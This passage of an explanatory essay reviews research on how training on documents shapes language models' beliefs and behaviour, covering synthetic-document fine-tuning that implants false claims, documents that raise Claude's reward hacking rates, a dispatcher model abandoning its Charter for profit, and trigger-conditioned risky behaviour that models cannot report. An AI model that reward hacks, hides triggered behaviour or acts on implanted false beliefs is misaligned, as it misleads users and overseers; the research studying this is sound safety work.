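The effects shrank but mostly remained statistically significant. The researchers also had Llama-2 7B give each teacher's name before the gender, so it usually had to generate a man's or a woman's name first. The effect was still 0.87, which matching words can't easily explain.

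Making the model larger increased the effect surprisingly little. The largest GPT-3 had over 400 times as many weights as the smallest, but the effect in the original version rose only from 0.31 to 0.52. An effect of 0.52 moves a probability of 20% to about 30%, whereas a model whose predictions fully reflected the statements would have been at around 90%. Llama-2 13B showed a smaller effect than Llama-2 7B.

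Meinke and Evans leave open when the reasoning happens. A model might retrieve the statement about Italy as it writes the profile, or it might have derived what Italian profiles should look like during training and stored the result. This matters for the shared-state view because, if the result is stored separately, training on a statement can change behaviour even though no single state underlies both the statement and the behaviour.

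### Training on synthetic documents

More recent experiments have produced much stronger effects, mainly by training on far more text. The method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, uses one language model to write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and then trains another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents for each claim. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F.

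The researchers then gave the model tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. For the cake claim, these included writing code for a smart oven, explaining safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Except on the most absurd claims, the model's output was usually consistent with the false claim. This mostly remained true even when a second model argued against the claim for several turns, or when the prompt included a warning that the model had just learned something false. These results differ greatly from the 17% in the chatbot experiment, and from the cases where models could recite facts but not chain them together.

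When the number of documents was held at 40,000, writing them from a wider range of instructions hardly changed how the model answered direct questions about the claim, but greatly improved its performance on the indirect tasks, which required using the claim. As with the puzzles about invented countries, a defender of the skill-only view can attribute this improvement to practice, since the documents describe many of the claim's consequences. The model may even have read some of the conclusions it appeared to infer. But the documents were mostly articles and reports, not working sessions with an oven's software, so the model must have transferred something from what it read to that task.

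The most absurd claims gave more mixed results. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but when researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. We would expect this on the many-mechanisms view, since asking the model to look for errors could lead it to use older knowledge.

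Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used the word vectors from Gurnee and colleagues' swaps to measure how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" figured in the middle layers of such models while they discussed a claim. In a model trained on documents about one false claim, these words barely figured when it discussed that claim, but still did when it discussed other false claims. So the training had changed how the model represented that particular claim, and had not just made it more likely to accept false claims in general.

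In their main experiment, they deliberately trained Qwen3-8B to be credulous. They used documents about thousands of false claims, each with its claim in a special tag at the start, and then put a new false claim in the tag. Before this training, the model treated such a claim as its own knowledge in only 9% of responses to simple questions, and nearly always said where the claim came from or rejected it. The figure was 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The new claims weren't in the documents, so the model must have learned something more like a skill, treating whatever the tag contains as true.

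Documents can also change a model's behaviour by describing it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained several Anthropic models on texts that discussed reward hacking (earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task) but gave no examples of it. In the largest model, texts saying that Claude often reward hacks raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while texts saying that it never does lowered it to 3.5%. Realistic further training, of the kind used to make a model a helpful assistant, removed much of the effect.

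### What a little contrary practice does

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) again tested statements against examples, on a much larger scale. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about a Charter, a set of rules for choosing crews fairly that never mentions cost. They then trained the models on 8,192 sample decisions in which the crew chosen under the Charter was also the cheapest, so the samples didn't reveal whether the dispatcher was trying to follow the Charter or minimise cost.

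In test cases where the two motives conflict, GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open model, followed the Charter 90% of the time. Models trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers instead chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The text alone had therefore determined what the models learned from identical examples. But when only 164 of the samples, or 2%, clearly favoured profit, the rate of following the Charter fell from 90% to 13%.

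The model that no longer followed the Charter could still state its rules, and its answers still expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit. Its behaviour had changed without a matching change in its statements, which is one half of a double dissociation.

This may not be a split in knowledge, though, since drivers can know the speed limit and still speed. After the contrary examples, the more expensive it was to follow the Charter, the less often the model did so. This looks more like weighing the rule against the cost than losing the rule. In a related experiment, models that reasoned before choosing sometimes used the Charter to narrow down the crews, even quoting it, before picking the cheapest.

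Clearer evidence about knowledge comes from an experiment in which all the sample decisions followed the Charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. Training on documents about the Charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and the smaller Gemma-3-27B's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. In another test, using an invented version of Python, training on code that used four new rules made models less likely to follow four others they had only read about.

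Training on statements can clearly change a model's behaviour, but much of the benefit seems to come from text that shows the fact in use. This is a problem for a simple version of the shared-state view, according to which a good description should be enough.

### Models that describe what they have learned

Training on behaviour can also change what a model says. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell Me About Yourself* that models trained only to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of Betley's experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*.

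In the first experiment, a model learns to prefer gambles to safe rewards, for example a 50% chance of a large prize to a smaller certain one. The researchers then ask it whether it prefers risk or safety, or how risk-seeking it is on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, a model learns to write code with security flaws, and the researchers ask it how secure its code is. The third uses a game called Make Me Say, in which a model tries to get someone to say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it first or revealing its aim. The researchers then ask the model which word it wants the user to say, and have it choose from a list or give a definition.

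These are the shares of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour:

| What the researchers added | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Minimal adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

An adapter is the small set of added weights that LoRA trains. The models were weakest at the word game, perhaps because it involves pursuing a hidden aim through a whole conversation rather than just expressing a preference. A single steering vector did about as well as training thousands or millions of weights.

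### Why one direction can change both

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had already found this in Gemma 3 12B, and offered an explanation for it. A LoRA adapter changes a layer's output for input $x$ from $Wx$ to

$$Wx + \tfrac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx,$$

where $W$ holds the original weights, $A$ and $B$ the new ones, $r$ is the adapter's rank and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The added part can point in up to $r$ independent directions, depending on the input. Wang and colleagues used a rank of 64, so their adapters could have done something quite different for each prompt.

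The researchers compared what the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example with what it added at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the additions lay along the same line, so the adapter was in effect a steering vector. When the researchers trained a steering vector directly, without an adapter, the model learned the behaviour and could usually describe it too. For models that had learned to play safe, the words closest to the adapter's vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

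The minimal adapter in the table shows that adding one direction was enough. Its rank of 1 meant it could add only one.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Let $f_{\text{do}}$ be the log odds that the model picks the gamble, and $f_{\text{say}}$ the log odds that it answers "risk" when asked what it prefers. If $g_{\text{do}}$ and $g_{\text{say}}$ are the directions in the layer's activations in which these rise fastest, adding a small vector $v$ changes them by about

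$$\Delta f_{\text{do}} \approx g_{\text{do}} \cdot v, \qquad \Delta f_{\text{say}} \approx g_{\text{say}} \cdot v.$$

Training on gambles does not use $f_{\text{say}}$. It pushes $v$ towards $g_{\text{do}}$, so $v \approx \eta\, g_{\text{do}}$ for some positive $\eta$. The model's description of itself changes by about $\eta\, g_{\text{do}} \cdot g_{\text{say}}$. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this product would be close to zero if $g_{\text{do}}$ and $g_{\text{say}}$ were unrelated. If the description changes a lot, the later layers must respond to overlapping directions in the two tasks.

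Wang and colleagues suggest that the overlap occurs because fine-tuning strengthens a representation of risk that the model already had from its original training. This would be the easiest way to produce risky choices, but many of the model's circuits use that representation, so everything else that depends on it would also change.

### Cases that one direction covers, and cases it doesn't

The explanation works best when a model learns one general tendency for which it already has a concept, but it also extends to some cases that look more like learning a fact. In one task, a model learns the distances between "City 12345" and various real cities, and then has to identify the city. In another, it sees the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, and has to describe the function. Vectors could produce these abilities too, but the researchers added them only at the code name,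 so they had supplied part of the fact themselves, namely which name the information belongs to.

In the experiments with statements, the model must have linked the information to particular subjects, because a single general shift in its behaviour can't explain the results. Berglund and colleagues taught one model about seven chatbots with different habits, and making German more likely everywhere would have made all seven speak German. Meinke and Evans shifted a model towards male teachers for some countries and female teachers for others in the same training run. A uniform shift in either direction would have helped with half of the countries and hurt with the other half, so the average effect would have been near zero.

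Models may also be unable to report behaviour that depends on a trigger. Wang and colleagues trained models to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger, and to play safe otherwise. Adding the same vector to every prompt produced this conditional behaviour almost perfectly, probably by changing how much the last token attends to the trigger. But neither these models nor those with adapters could report having a trigger, and they did worse on such questions than the original model. Betley and colleagues had better results with their own models. At least in Gemma, then, a vector can change what a model does without giving it a correct description of its new behaviour.

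One direction may also be too little for a model to explain its decisions. *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a paper on training models to explain their own answers, found that a model's explanations can come to fit its changed behaviour better than its original behaviour, even though the explanations it trains on stay the same. This happened with full fine-tuning and with adapters of sufficiently high rank, but not with low-rank ones. The paper tested no rank below 32, so the result doesn't test a single vector directly.

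### A shared state or a change of topic?

On one reading, the risk vector supports the shared-state view, because one internal state causes both the risky choices and the answer "risk", and a vector for caution changes both to match. Gurnee and colleagues chose their vector for its effect on speech, whereas the researchers here found the risk vector by training on choices, and it affected speech as well.

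On the other reading, the vector works like a mood. A gloomy person may make gloomy decisions and name a gloomy word when asked for one, without noticing the gloom that causes both. Similarly, a model with "risk" turned up might answer "risk" to almost any question that allows it. Researchers could test this by asking the model whether a nervous pensioner prefers risk or safety. If it answers "risk" again, its answer about itself was not a report of something it knows.

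*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can greatly change a model's answers without any knowledge behind the change. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. Both copies changed their political answers, sometimes drastically, but the changes were similar and didn't clearly lean left or right. When Terry asked the copies to justify unusual answers, they often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. They may have only learned to express opinions, or have become less coherent.

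The word game result is harder to explain as a general change in disposition. A model loses the game if it says "ring" itself, so training should not make it say the word more often, but it often names the word afterwards. Training might still have shifted it towards the topic of weddings and bells, which could lead it to pick "ring" from a list with "jungle" and "library". A better test would also include "bride" and "bell" in the list.

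Bozoukov and colleagues also looked for a general capacity for self-description and found none. Their vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly at right angles, but this is weak evidence against a general capacity, because Wang and colleagues got quite different vectors even when they trained on the same function several times. Stronger evidence is that each vector had little effect on the other task, with only 10–22% of answers showing awareness of the behaviour. Each model seems to have acquired one tendency that affects both what it says and what it does, without any separate knowledge of itself.

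Even if that tendency counts as a shared state, it isn't about anything in particular. Knowing that Dallas is in Texas is about Dallas, and doesn't make someone more inclined to put every city in Texas. The cake claim is closer to this kind of knowledge, because it affected both what the model said about cakes and the code it wrote for ovens, while other false claims still registered as false. Slocum and colleagues found that even a rank-1 adapter could implant claims of this kind if they trained it for ten passes through the documents instead of one. To test whether the direct answer and the oven code depend on the same state, researchers could reverse what such an adapter adds and check whether both return to 350°F together.
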